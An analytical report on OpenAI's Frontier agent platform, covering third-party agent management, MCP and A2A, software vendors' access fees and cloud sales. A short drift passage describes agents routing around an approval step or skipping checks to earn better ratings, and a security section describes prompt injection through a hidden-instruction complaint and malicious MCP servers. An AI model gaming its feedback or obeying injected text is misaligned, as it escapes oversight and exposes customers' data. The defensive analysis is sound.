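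In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and to withhold future models, including Astra, in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor also gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

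IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that OpenAI's decision to stop supplying models to Cursor turned model access into a competitive weapon and helped OpenAI's Codex. Tunguz cited the decision as a sign that AI was "sorting itself into closed camps". Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

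The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), a Reuters story, confirms the reversal. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says it got stronger protections in return over how others use its models and their output. Even under the original plan, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. The main harm to Cursor was probably a delay in getting Astra.

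This is limited evidence about Frontier. Cursor was buying models from OpenAI, and OpenAI was not supervising or grading Cursor's agents. The dispute also involved specific complaints about broken contracts and a buyer OpenAI had been fighting in court. It doesn't show that OpenAI would mistreat a Claude-based agent on Frontier, or that it routinely cuts off competitors, since it later signed a new deal with one.

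It does show that OpenAI was prepared to withdraw its models from a product after a competitor bought it, with about eleven weeks' notice, and to hold back its newest model immediately. Suppose the retailer buys its complaints agent from a start-up that uses OpenAI's models, and Google then buys the start-up. If the start-up's contract has a clause like Cursor's, the agent could lose its model. A neutral manager wouldn't prevent that. The retailer would be safer with an agent that can switch to another company's model and a contract that requires the vendor to keep one ready.

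## Whether Frontier can manage agents built by other companies

OpenAI promised that Frontier would manage other vendors' agents, but "manage" could mean at least five things: listing an agent, giving it an identity and permissions, letting it read the business context, running it in Frontier's runtime, and evaluating and improving it. Some of these need little help from the agent's maker, but others are impossible without it. Suppose the retailer buys its complaints agent from a start-up that runs the agent on its own servers.

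### What each step requires

Listing the agent is easy. An administrator could type in its name, owner and maker, or Frontier could fetch those details through an API if the start-up offers one. But the entry could soon be out of date, because the start-up might move the agent to a cheaper model without telling anyone. The list would also leave out any agents that employees had signed up for on their own.

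To give the agent an identity and permissions, the retailer issues it credentials, much as it would for a contractor, and each system the agent uses has to check them. If Frontier controls the credentials, an administrator can cancel them there without the start-up's help, and the agent can no longer open customer records. However, Frontier can't take back records that the agent has already copied to the start-up's servers, and it doesn't control accounts the agent got some other way. If someone gave the agent a password for the ticketing tool last year, that password still works. Okta, which wants companies to use its identity software for this job, similarly says that a platform may manage permissions within its own ecosystem, but agents also work in personnel systems and cloud infrastructure.

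For the agent to read the business context, the start-up's engineers have to make it request the retailer's data and definitions and use what comes back. Frontier can log the requests but can't detect whether the agent then followed the retailer's current refund policy or an older version in its own memory.

Letting the agent add to the context would be riskier. In *Who Governs the Agents?*, an essay from the week after Frontier's launch, Stanley points out that a wrong entry in a database causes errors in a predictable place, while a wrong entry in shared memory can distort agents' judgment in many kinds of tasks. If the start-up's agent recorded that customers no longer need to send photographs of damaged goods, the retailer's other agents might act on it too. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether outside agents may write to the context or only read it.

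Running the agent in Frontier's runtime is the most demanding option for the start-up, which would have to hand over its software or rebuild it to work there. The start-up sells that software, so it may well refuse. If it agreed, Frontier could restrict which websites the agent reaches, hold its files and pause it in the middle of a task. Frontier can do none of this while the agent stays on the start-up's servers. The closest substitute is to cancel the agent's credentials, which might leave a refund half finished. The Agents API doesn't solve the problem, because it is for building new agents on OpenAI's harness.

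The agent can be partly evaluated from outside, because the retailer's order system shows which refunds it paid and someone can check them against the policy. To show why the agent paid them, Frontier needs a trace, which is a record of each step the agent took, including the tools it called and the information it used. If the agent runs on the start-up's servers, the start-up has to provide most of that record.

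Stanley argues that traces aren't enough either, and that "model-agnostic governance is shallow governance". Research suggests that signs of trouble often appear in a model's internal activity before they appear in an agent's behavior. OpenAI may be able to detect those signs in its own models, but it almost certainly can't in Anthropic's or Google's. Stanley suggests that model makers could share a risk score based on this activity without revealing the model itself. His concern is reasonable for the future, but OpenAI hasn't said that Frontier uses such signals even for its own models. For now, whether Frontier gets traces at all matters more to a buyer.

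Improving the agent means changing its instructions, memory, tools or model, and the start-up controls all four. The retailer might learn from Frontier that the agent handles cross-border refunds badly, but would have to ask the start-up to fix the problem.

### Drift within permissions

An agent can also start to behave badly without breaking any access rule. Stanley imagines a purchasing agent that learns from past orders that one approval step often causes delays, and over time starts routing orders around it. Its permissions don't stop it because it only uses systems it is allowed to use, but nobody authorized it to skip the approval.

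The example works only if the approval step is a custom that the software doesn't enforce. Companies can prevent some drift by turning customs into fixed rules. For example, the purchasing system can reject every order that lacks a manager's approval. They can't do that where they want the agent to use judgment. The retailer might let its complaints agent refund up to $50 and expect it to check the courier's records first. If the agent learns that customers rate it higher when it pays immediately, it may check less and less often, and every refund will still be within the limit.

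The retailer could detect this without seeing inside the agent. If refunds rise from 30% of complaints to 45% in a few months, and the courier isn't losing more parcels, the agent has probably changed. The retailer needs traces to find out how the agent changed, and needs access to whatever the agent learned from to reverse the change.

How hard it is to remove a bad lesson depends on how the agent learns. If the agent keeps notes on past cases, someone can find the bad notes and delete them, according to Stanley. If its makers condense many cases into general strategies, it is harder to work out which cases produced a bad strategy. If they retrain the model on the results of its work, nobody can remove a single lesson without retraining the model again. A retailer that buys an agent may not know which of these methods its maker uses.

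In February, Stanley judged Frontier's controls to be largely static, mainly access roles, audit trails and limits that a company sets when it deploys an agent. Stanley's essay also said that Frontier's design could later allow it to detect drift, because it can record detailed traces as agents run. But this advantage depends on the agent running in Frontier, so Frontier could monitor the start-up's agent only about as well as any outside monitoring tool.

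### Conflicting reports from the launch

OpenAI said in its launch post that Frontier's approach applied to agents that companies build themselves, get from OpenAI or have "integrated from other vendors". TechRadar's *OpenAI introduces Frontier, an easier way to manage all your AI agents* also reported that customers could manage third-party agents, and that each agent would have its own identity, permissions and guardrails. Some press accounts of the briefing named Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among the companies whose agents Frontier could manage. Lin listed Microsoft, Oracle and SAP, and Axios described Frontier's features but named no competitor's agents.

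VentureBeat was more doubtful. It reported that OpenAI had not made clear whether it would open Frontier to other vendors' models and tools, and had not said whether customers could bring third-party tools they already used.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because VentureBeat was writing about models and tools, while the others were about agents. VentureBeat was comparing Frontier with Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which lets developers choose among several companies' models when building an agent. Even if Frontier doesn't offer that choice, it could still accept a finished agent that runs on Claude. In that case, the retailer could manage a Claude-based agent in Frontier but not build one there.

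*Management for Agents* says that administrators can import agents built on any model, and OpenAI promised in its launch post to integrate applications that customers already use, which surely include some third-party tools. Most likely, OpenAI had decided to accept outside agents in principle but had not settled the details or did not want to discuss them. This would fit its spokesperson's remark to TechTarget that Frontier was not yet a packaged product.

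OpenAI seems to have published no documentation for Frontier, which could have settled whether it can manage other companies' agents. In November the diagram on OpenAI's product page still included third-party agents, but the page named none and gave no procedure for registering one. The main menu of OpenAI's developer site, visible in OpenAI's *Agents*, has entries for plugins and for agents built in ChatGPT but none for Frontier. OpenAI may give documentation to customers privately, which would make sense for a product it sells by negotiation. No customer appears to have said publicly that it runs an agent from an OpenAI competitor under Frontier.

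### The Frontier Partners

The six Frontier Partners are the outside companies most likely to have agents working on the platform. Abridge and Ambience sell software that turns doctors' conversations with patients into medical notes. Decagon and Sierra sell customer service agents, Harvey sells AI tools for lawyers, and Clay sells software for finding and contacting potential customers.

OpenAI said that the partners had committed "to go deep with Frontier" and would learn what customers need, design solutions and support deployment. This could mean bringing their existing agents under Frontier's management or building new ones for it. VentureBeat wrote that they were designing solutions "within Frontier", which sounds more like building new ones. The launch post doesn't specify which models the partners' agents use or which of the five steps Frontier would perform on them.

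Success with one of these partners would prove only part of OpenAI's promise. If a Harvey agent ran on an OpenAI model, it would show that Frontier can manage another company's agent, but not that it can manage one built on a competitor's model. OpenAI also chose these six companies and works closely with them, so other vendors might find it harder to get an agent onto the platform.

### Agent2Agent

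If all agent makers followed one standard, OpenAI wouldn't need a separate arrangement with each of them. The obvious candidate is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created. According to Tyk's *The practical guide to A2A agent framework integrations*, A2A reached version 1.0 in 2026 and is now under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

An agent that follows A2A publishes a "card", a small file describing what it can do, at a standard web address. Another agent can read the card, send a task, follow its progress and receive the result, or cancel the task if it takes too long. If Frontier supported A2A, it could list the start-up's agent more easily and give it work. Frontier would still not get the agent's full traces or control its permissions, because A2A lets agents work together without revealing their memory, tools or internal steps.

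There is no public sign that Frontier supports A2A. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Frontier was built on open standards but didn't name any. The Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, provides some indirect evidence. *feat* (Oxygen56, 2026), an addition to the SDK proposed by an outside developer, contains code that would let agents built with the SDK exchange tasks with A2A agents in both directions.

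OpenAI's automated reviewer found several bugs in the code. One bug returned an outside agent's refusal of a task as a successful result, which shows how little information a platform may have about an agent it doesn't run. At the retailer, Frontier could have counted complaints as resolved when the start-up's agent had declined to handle them. The first version was closed because of a technical change, not because OpenAI rejected it, and Oxygen56 resubmitted the code with fixes on 2 June. However, an SDK maintainer told another contributor of A2A code that there were no immediate plans to support A2A. OpenAI could still add A2A to Frontier separately, but the SDK would have been a natural place to start.

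### What OpenAI launched afterwards

Since February, OpenAI has released several other products for building and managing agents. These work with agents that run on OpenAI's own technology, but none seems to let customers manage an agent from another company.

Employees build workspace agents in ChatGPT and share them with colleagues. Kobsik (2026) describes them in *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production-ready for businesses* as customizable versions of ChatGPT, mostly for internal use. According to Claw Times' *OpenAI Launches Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, Replacing Custom GPTs with Team-Level Automation*, administrators can control which tools each group of employees can connect to the agents, monitor every run and suspend any agent. OpenAI can offer that much control because it runs the agents itself. According to an OpenAI help page, customers create and manage them within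 ChatGPT and Slack.

Presence, the customer support product, overlaps more with Frontier. The same help page calls it a platform for "building, deploying, operating, and continuously improving governed AI agents". That would nearly describe Frontier too, but Presence uses OpenAI's models and OpenAI doesn't mention outside agents. OpenAI (2026) describes evaluation and improvement in more detail in its launch post for Presence than it has for Frontier. Before launch, simulated conversations test whether an agent reaches the right outcome, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and passes difficult cases to a person. After launch, Codex analyzes real conversations and proposes changes. Staff test each change against the version in use and approve a gradual rollout.

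Presence resolves 75% of issues on OpenAI's own English-language telephone support line without human help. The Codex process reduced the share of calls that went to a person by 15 percentage points in ten days. This is good evidence that OpenAI can quickly improve an agent when it controls the whole system. To do the same for the start-up's complaints agent, OpenAI would need permission to test changes from the start-up, which now competes with Presence.

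OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes the announcements at its developer conference on 29 September as expanding its commitment to "an open ecosystem", with ChatGPT as a "shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate". The main agents OpenAI announced were its own dots, always-on assistants that run on GPT-6 Astra. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, tested one for several days and came to rely on it, but had frequent problems with permissions and dropped messages. OpenAI evidently had work to do on permissions for agents it makes and runs itself, and permissions for agents on other companies' servers are likely to be harder to manage.

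OpenAI now lets developers build full applications inside ChatGPT as plugins. OpenAI's agents and users can work with these plugins, but a plugin doesn't put another company's agent under OpenAI's supervision. OpenAI also opened a Marketplace, where large customers can spend part of the money they have committed to OpenAI on other companies' software. It started with 32 partners, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* by the Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) explain that customers sign a contract with the partner, which then invoices them. If the retailer bought its complaints agent through the Marketplace, it could pay for the agent out of its commitment to OpenAI, but it apparently wouldn't get any new way to control it.

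None of the dozens of other changes OpenAI listed for business customers between 9 September and 26 October lets an administrator bring in an agent from another company. The most relevant is a page where administrators can see what each outside application may access and revoke that access. Frontier would need something similar to control an outside agent's permissions.

OpenAI is also making its own agents manageable outside Frontier. It announced specialist dots, which companies set up for jobs such as accounting, marketing and legal work. *OpenAI ：正与微软合作，将专业版 Dots 智能体接入* (2026), from the Chinese news service 新浪财经, reported that OpenAI was working with Microsoft to connect these dots to Agent 365 and its security controls. In November Microsoft included OpenAI among the outside platforms whose agents were getting Entra identities. Microsoft publishes instructions for connecting outside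 platforms to Agent 365, but OpenAI appears to have published none for registering a Copilot agent in Frontier. On public evidence, a company that wants to manage OpenAI's and Microsoft's agents together therefore has a clearer route through Microsoft.

### Findings for each step

OpenAI has given no public example of Frontier performing any of the five steps on another company's agent. HP's experience isn't such an example, because it concerns agents built with OpenAI's tools.

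| Step | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| List the agent | Promised | OpenAI includes third-party agents in its text and diagram, but has published no registration procedure |
| Give it an identity and permissions | Promised | OpenAI says every agent gets both; how far they apply to an agent on its maker's servers is unknown |
| Let it read the business context | Promised | OpenAI says outside software teams can build agents that use the shared context |
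| Run it in Frontier's runtime | Unknown | OpenAI calls the runtime open, but hasn't explained how a vendor would move a finished agent into it |
| Evaluate and improve it | Evaluation promised, improvement unknown | The diagram places third-party agents above the evaluation layer; OpenAI hasn't said what traces it needs or who could change the agent |

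## How Frontier's agents reach outside data and applications

The retailer's complaints agent, whoever made it, can't do much until it can read and change customer records. At launch, OpenAI said Frontier connects data warehouses, CRM programs, ticketing tools and internal applications. It did not publish a list of connectors for particular products, such as Salesforce or Workday, showing what an agent can read and change in each. OpenAI's product page still lists only categories of system.

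OpenAI promises much less by naming a category, such as CRM programs, than by naming a specific connector. It could say that Frontier connects to CRM programs even if an agent could only read contacts from one of them. A buyer needs to know whether Frontier supports the program it uses, whether agents can change records there, and who repairs the connection when the program's maker updates it.

OpenAI said companies could use their data "where it lives" through open standards, without converting it to new formats. MCP was the only such standard OpenAI's spokesperson could give TechTarget details about on launch day, so it is the best public indication of how Frontier's agents probably reach other systems.

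### How MCP works

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the problem MCP addressed. A model without tools can only suggest steps for a person to carry out, and it has to guess at anything it can't see. With MCP, a small program called a server sits in front of each system and offers "tools", such as looking up a customer. Another program, the client, connects the agent to the server.

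The client sends requests to the server's web address, or to a server program running on the same machine. Until July 2026, the two had to exchange identifying details first and then keep a session open. The current version of the protocol drops both requirements, and each request now carries the client's identity and protocol version. A large company can therefore run many copies of a server and let any of them handle a request, according to the project maintainers' blog, Model Context Protocol (2026). If a task takes several calls, the server can give the agent a reference number to include in each later call.

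Model Context Protocol (2025) sets out the next step, authorization, in detail. If the client requests customer data without credentials, the server rejects the request and returns information on where to get permission and which "scopes" to request. A scope is a named permission, such as reading customer records. The client then applies to an authorization server, where a person may have to approve the request, and receives a temporary access token. The token is valid at only one MCP server, so the ticketing tool can't use a token meant for the CRM program. If the agent later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server's response identifies the missing scope, and the client can request a broader token.

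The 2026 revision tightened these rules. For example, a client may no longer reuse credentials from one authorization server at another, according to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026). But authorization is still optional in MCP, at least in the 2025 text, so a vendor can truthfully say it supports MCP even if its server doesn't check anyone's permissions.

The client then requests a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description for the model, and a definition of its inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to list only the tools that the token's scopes permit. An agent that may only read records might therefore receive a list that omits the CRM program's tool for paying refunds.

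When the model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, which does the work and returns a result. The result can be text, structured data, an error message that helps the model correct itself, or a request for something more, such as a person's confirmation. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call.

MCP is widely used. Its maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main toolkits for building with it, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all endorsed the July version. (Developers' automated systems download the same toolkit repeatedly, so the number of users is far smaller.) Software companies also want to help shape the rules for agents. SAP, the German maker of finance and supply chain software, joined the Agentic AI Foundation within days of its launch in December 2025 because those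 rules were still being written, according to *SAP at the Agentic AI Foundation* (Fempel, 2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have said which version of MCP Frontier supports.

### Connecting from OpenAI's servers or the customer's network

OpenAI's *MCP connections* describes how agents built with its Agents API can use MCP to reach outside data and applications. It doesn't cover Frontier, which may work differently, but it shows how OpenAI approaches the problem.

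By default, OpenAI's servers make the connection. The retailer's developer supplies the web address of an MCP server, such as the one for its CRM program. OpenAI's service finds the server's tools, calls them and passes the results to the agent. The developer can store credentials in a "vault", and OpenAI uses the credential that matches the server's address. This setup suits software that the retailer already rents over the internet, because OpenAI has to be able to reach the server.

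It doesn't suit an order database on the retailer's private network, but that connection can run from the environment where the agent works, which the retailer can host itself. A program inside the network calls the database's MCP server at an internal address or starts a server on the same machine. OpenAI's sample code starts a server this way for a tiny customer database. The agent sends a customer's number and gets back a name and a subscription plan.

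The vault doesn't work for connections from inside the network, so credentials need more care there. If the agent's environment starts the server itself, code the agent writes could read the server's credentials. OpenAI recommends keeping credentials outside the environment, in a trusted intermediary that adds them to each request.

A private connection doesn't keep the data away from OpenAI either. The order database stays off the public internet, but the agent's harness runs on OpenAI's side and receives what the tools return. OpenAI says the Agents API retains the state of each session and supports data residency only in the United States. Customers can't choose zero data retention, even if they host the environment themselves. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether Frontier has the same limits, so a company with strict rules about customer data would need to ask.

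### A complaint handled call by call

OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) describes a Frontier agent that resolves a customer's issue by getting context from the CRM program, checking policies, filing an update and escalating only when necessary. OpenAI doesn't show the individual calls, but at the retailer they might look like this, with invented tool names.

| Step | Call | System | Permission the agent needs |
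|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record | `get_customer`, with the customer's number | CRM program | Read customer records |
| Check policy | `search_policy`, with "late parcel" | Policy library | Read refund policies |
| File the update | `update_case`, with the case number and a note | CRM program | Edit complaint cases |
| Escalate if needed | `assign_ticket`, with the ticket number and the manager's queue | Ticketing tool | Reassign tickets |

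A customer writes that a $240 coat is two weeks late. The agent's first call returns her country, her order and her earlier complaints. The second returns the retailer's policy, which is to refund parcels more than ten days late but to require a manager's approval for any refund above $200. The agent records in the case that a refund is due and awaiting approval, then moves the ticket to the manager's queue.

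The agent needs four permissions across three systems, and two of those permissions let it make changes. Paying the refund would require a fifth, which is the riskiest because the retailer has to limit the amount as well as the type of action. MCP doesn't define a standard scope for "refunds up to $200", so the payment system or its server has to enforce the limit. If the agent tries to pay $240, the server can return an error that states the limit, and a well-designed agent would then escalate. Putting the limit only in the agent's instructions would be much weaker, because models sometimes fail to follow them.

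The retailer also has to decide whose permissions apply. The agent could act for the employee who is using it and see only what that employee may see. Or it could act under its own identity, which makes more sense for complaints that arrive at night. Under MCP, a client acting for a person should ask for broader permission when it needs it, while one acting on its own behalf may abandon the request instead. Frontier gives every agent its own identity, but OpenAI also writes that agents can "act on your behalf", and it hasn't explained how the two fit together.

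### What a shared protocol saves

An open protocol saves work in the same way as the shared layer OpenAI proposes. If eight agents all use the same 12 systems, engineers write eight clients and 12 servers, 20 in total, instead of up to 96 adapters (8 × 12).

If each agent needs only three systems, though, the company would write 24 adapters without the protocol, only four more than the 20 it would need with it. Sharing the work between companies may save more, because the CRM program's maker can write one MCP server for all its customers.

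If all eight agents ran on Frontier, OpenAI could achieve much the same result with 12 proprietary connectors, but only Frontier's agents could use them. The retailer should prefer MCP servers even where a proprietary connector is equally good, because Claude or a Microsoft agent could use the servers too.

Systems connected through MCP can still define the same term differently. The retailer's CRM program might count anyone with an account as a customer, while the data warehouse counts anyone who bought something in the past year and the ticketing tool counts every email address that has ever sent a complaint. An agent that queries all three for the number of customers who had late parcels could get three different answers, each correct by its own system's definition. Frontier's business context layer is supposed to resolve such conflicts, but someone at the retailer still has to choose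 the definition.

MCP also has smaller gaps. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the specification leaves the client to tell them apart. Under the specification, clients also shouldn't rely on a server's descriptions of how its tools behave unless they trust the server. MCP doesn't give an agent the right to use a system. An owner that supports the protocol can still charge for each call, limit the number of calls or forbid some uses.

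### Snowflake, Databricks and ServiceNow

OpenAI has agreements with three large companies that hold or process business data. The agreements mainly put OpenAI's models inside those companies' products rather than giving Frontier ready-made connections.

Snowflake runs a cloud platform where more than 12,600 companies store and analyze data. OpenAI (2026) announced a multi-year, $200 million partnership with Snowflake on 2 February, three days before it launched Frontier. Snowflake's customers can use OpenAI's models to build agents and ask questions about their data without moving it. The announcement mentions AgentKit and other developer tools as areas for future work, but not Frontier.

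In June, Snowflake (2026) announced that OpenAI's models were generally available on its platform to customers on any of the three big clouds. It called its platform the "agentic control plane", which supplies business definitions, permissions and monitoring, and called OpenAI the "frontier intelligence layer". OpenAI wants Frontier to supply those same three things, so a company that accepted Snowflake's description would buy OpenAI's models but have less need for Frontier.

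Databricks, which also sells a platform for storing and analyzing data, has a similar but older agreement with OpenAI. In September 2025, it announced a $100 million partnership that made OpenAI's models available to its more than 20,000 customers, who can use them in Agent Bricks, its product for building and evaluating agents (Databricks, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Databricks would keep offering Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama. The deal came more than four months before Frontier, and Databricks hasn't since presented it as a Frontier connection. In *OpenAI and Databricks at DAIS 2026*, a post on Databricks' website, Amori (2026) divides the work much as Snowflake does, with Databricks providing context and governance and OpenAI providing "advanced intelligence."

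ServiceNow's customers run more than 80 billion workflows a year on its platform, such as approving a purchase or fixing a laptop. In January OpenAI (2026) announced that its models would be a "preferred intelligence capability" on the platform. The models can summarize cases, answer employees' questions and start workflows. This agreement, too, supplies models but doesn't connect ServiceNow to Frontier. ServiceNow (2026) says that its own AI Control Tower, which competes with Frontier, governs and coordinates the AI.

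OpenAI came closest to linking these deals to Frontier in April. In a passage about Frontier, Dresser named Snowflake and Databricks among the partners that help companies integrate "OpenAI's intelligence" into their existing data systems. She was describing where OpenAI's models are deployed and didn't mention a connector that Frontier's agents could use. A Frontier agent can probably query data in Snowflake or Databricks through MCP or an ordinary API, as another company's agent could, but the partnerships aren't evidence that OpenAI has already built the connection.

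### System owners' limits and charges

In 2026 several business software companies began to charge for outside agents' access or restrict it. They had a financial reason, since an agent can make thousands of calls a day without adding a paid seat.

ServiceNow introduced Action Fabric in May. Constellation Research's *ServiceNow Knowledge 2026* (2026) explains that any agent that can connect through MCP can use the platform through Action Fabric. According to Fortune (2026), agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others have to pass through it, and ServiceNow logs what they do and enforces its permissions. Amit Zavery, ServiceNow's chief operating officer, told investors that the company will also meter this use and charge for it. The Information reported that a JPMorgan analyst called the charge effectively a tax on customers who use outside agents with their own data.

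A ServiceNow spokesperson confirmed to PYMNTS that the charge depends on how many operations an agent completes (*ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play*, 2026). If the retailer kept its complaints in ServiceNow and each took four operations, 10,000 complaints a month would mean 40,000 billable operations. An agent that retries failed calls or looks up the same record twice would cost more, even if it resolved no more complaints.

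HubSpot and Workday have similar plans. Workday's chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, said charging for agents' access could bring in considerable revenue. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, instead limits customers to 5,000 requests a day and 50,000 a month through its MCP server, with some exceptions. An agent making 5,000 requests a day would use up the monthly allowance in ten days.

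In April, Salesforce announced more than 60 new MCP tools that let outside agents start workflows, create records and run reports directly, according to Techzine (2026). This was an early step toward AIforce.

SAP's terms caused the biggest dispute. In April it changed its policy to forbid outside AI systems from using its APIs to "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through designs that SAP endorses. SAP exempted its own agents, called Joule. Thomas Saueressig, SAP's chief customer officer, told Techzine that outside agents had to go through Joule, using the A2A standard. Techzine objected that both the outside agent's model and Joule's would have to interpret every request, which adds cost and delay and makes the result less predictable. It also asked why SAP needed to force customers to use Joule if Joule was better. Customers had reason to take the terms seriously,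 because in 2017 a British judge had sided with SAP in a dispute over more than £54 million with the drinks company Diageo, whose staff had reached SAP data through Salesforce.

SAP (2026) gave security and traffic as its reasons. Automated requests were growing several times faster than human activity and caused sudden surges that its older APIs couldn't handle. These are real problems, and some SAP services had to slow down certain customers' requests to protect others. But rate limits could address the traffic without favoring Joule, so SAP's reasons don't fully explain the original rule.

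By summer SAP was interpreting the policy much less strictly. ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), from the association of SAP's American customers, reports that SAP had banned only one interface outright, which customers had used to copy data out in bulk. SAP had also released an MCP Gateway, which turns a customer's existing APIs into tools for agents and gives each agent its own limited credentials. Customers could also use another company's MCP server, at their own risk. In October SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, said the company follows an open strategy and its agent gateway offers "full interoperability" with other vendors' agents (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*).

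For Frontier, the MCP Gateway looks like the most practical way into SAP. SAP prefers A2A, but OpenAI hasn't said that Frontier supports it. The gateway was very new in July, when about 20 customers had tested it but none was using the released version in live operations. Its future price is also uncertain. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, has said that customers won't pay to access their own data, but Techzine reported that SAP would charge for each call to the gateway. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) warned that SAP was not yet discussing what customers would pay in 2027.

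OpenAI can't waive any of these terms. They apply to Frontier's rivals too, but they favor the software makers' own agents, which don't incur access fees from outside companies. So before comparing Frontier's price with Agentforce's or Joule's, the retailer should add the fees each system's owner will charge for Frontier's agents to access it.

### How much of the work people do

Connecting Frontier is still largely a project for engineers and takes much more of their work than a standard connector would, even though OpenAI criticized integrations for becoming one-off projects. At launch, OpenAI's spokesperson told TechTarget that its forward-deployed engineers would be "stitching the intelligence layer of Frontier" across customers' existing infrastructure.

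OpenAI soon needed more people than it had, and on 23 February it announced the Frontier Alliances, multi-year partnerships with four consulting firms. Kahn (2026) presented them in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* as part of OpenAI's fight to dominate the business market. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) mostly help executives decide where to use agents and how to reorganize work around them. Accenture and Capgemini also do technical work, and OpenAI says they help "wire Frontier into the systems and data" that companies run on. All four firms are training teams that OpenAI will certify, and they work alongside OpenAI's engineers.

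According to TechInformed, Dresser said OpenAI turned to consultancies because they already had close relationships with the companies it wanted to reach, and because demand was more than one company could handle. Those relationships mattered because OpenAI was new to this market. Mark Beccue, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that OpenAI's competitors already had account managers, contracts and customers' trust, which take years to build.

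The engineers on OpenAI's side now come from The OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI says embeds teams in businesses to integrate AI into critical systems and workflows. They help a customer design its agents and set up controls, and are supposed to leave behind "repeatable patterns" that the customer's own staff can extend. If that works, the second agent should need much less outside help than the first. This is hard to check because OpenAI hasn't published how many engineers a typical customer needs, for how long, or at what cost.

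Most of this work would remain even if every system had a perfect MCP server. At the retailer, someone has to find out which of two refund policies is current and negotiate access with ServiceNow or SAP. Better models may help, but the retailer's managers have to make the decisions. The consultancies also earn fees from integration, so they have less reason than OpenAI to make it quick. A buyer should budget for Frontier mainly as a consulting project, at least until OpenAI publishes connectors that customers can install themselves.

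### Access and security

Every new connection increases the damage an agent can do. An agent may make a mistake, such as copying one customer's address into another's case. Fortune reported that an AI agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user data with no outside attacker involved.

An attacker can also try to control the agent through the text it reads, which is called prompt injection. Someone could send the retailer a complaint containing hidden instructions to look up other customers and include their details in the reply. A language model cannot always distinguish instructions from the company using it from instructions in a document. The danger is greatest when one agent can read untrusted text, see private data and send messages outside the company. The complaints agent needs some of each ability to do its job.

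Attackers can also target MCP servers. SAP's lead architect, Christof Momm, noted that OWASP, a group that publishes widely used security guidance, now has a list of the ten most serious vulnerabilities for MCP. An MCP server that the retailer downloads from an unknown developer could contain malicious code or tool descriptions that mislead the model.

OpenAI's main protection is to give each agent an identity, whose access it says administrators can restrict to "exactly what each task requires". If the complaints agent can open only the record of the customer it is dealing with, hidden instructions to look up other customers will fail whatever the model does. OpenAI hasn't published how finely Frontier can set such limits. In the Agents API, developers can restrict which of a server's tools an agent can discover and call, but the server or the system behind it has to limit which records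 the agent can reach.

Frontier's logs help the retailer find out which records an agent opened and whether it had a good reason, but they don't stop the agent from sending the data. The retailer should also require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as large refunds or messages to many customers at once, and have the system that carries out the action enforce that requirement.

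## Which clouds Frontier runs on and who may sell it

The retailer may also care whose computers handle its customers' records. Suppose it keeps its order database on Google Cloud and has committed to spend $10 million there over three years in return for a discount. Before buying Frontier, it needs to know where its agents would run, where Frontier would run, and which companies could sell it the platform. The statement "Frontier is available on AWS" could refer to any of these.

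OpenAI promises that agents can run locally, in a company's own cloud or on OpenAI's servers, but the promise covers only the agents. OpenAI didn't exclude any cloud, so the complaints agent could presumably run on Google Cloud, next to the order database. As with private MCP connections, a company that hosts the agent may still send its data to OpenAI, because the model may run elsewhere. Customers can now run Claude on machines that AWS installs in their own data centers, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to offer this for the models behind Frontier.

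The cloud Frontier runs on matters because it holds the agents' shared business context. The choice of seller determines which contract the customer signs and whether the purchase counts toward an existing spending commitment. With Frontier, it apparently also determines the cloud, although in principle a company could buy software from one cloud provider and run it on another.

### The Amazon agreement

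On 27 February 2026, three weeks after it launched Frontier, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon. AWS became Frontier's "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider". This appears to mean that no other cloud company may sell Frontier, but OpenAI can still sell it directly. The wording doesn't seem to affect the consulting firms that help install Frontier.

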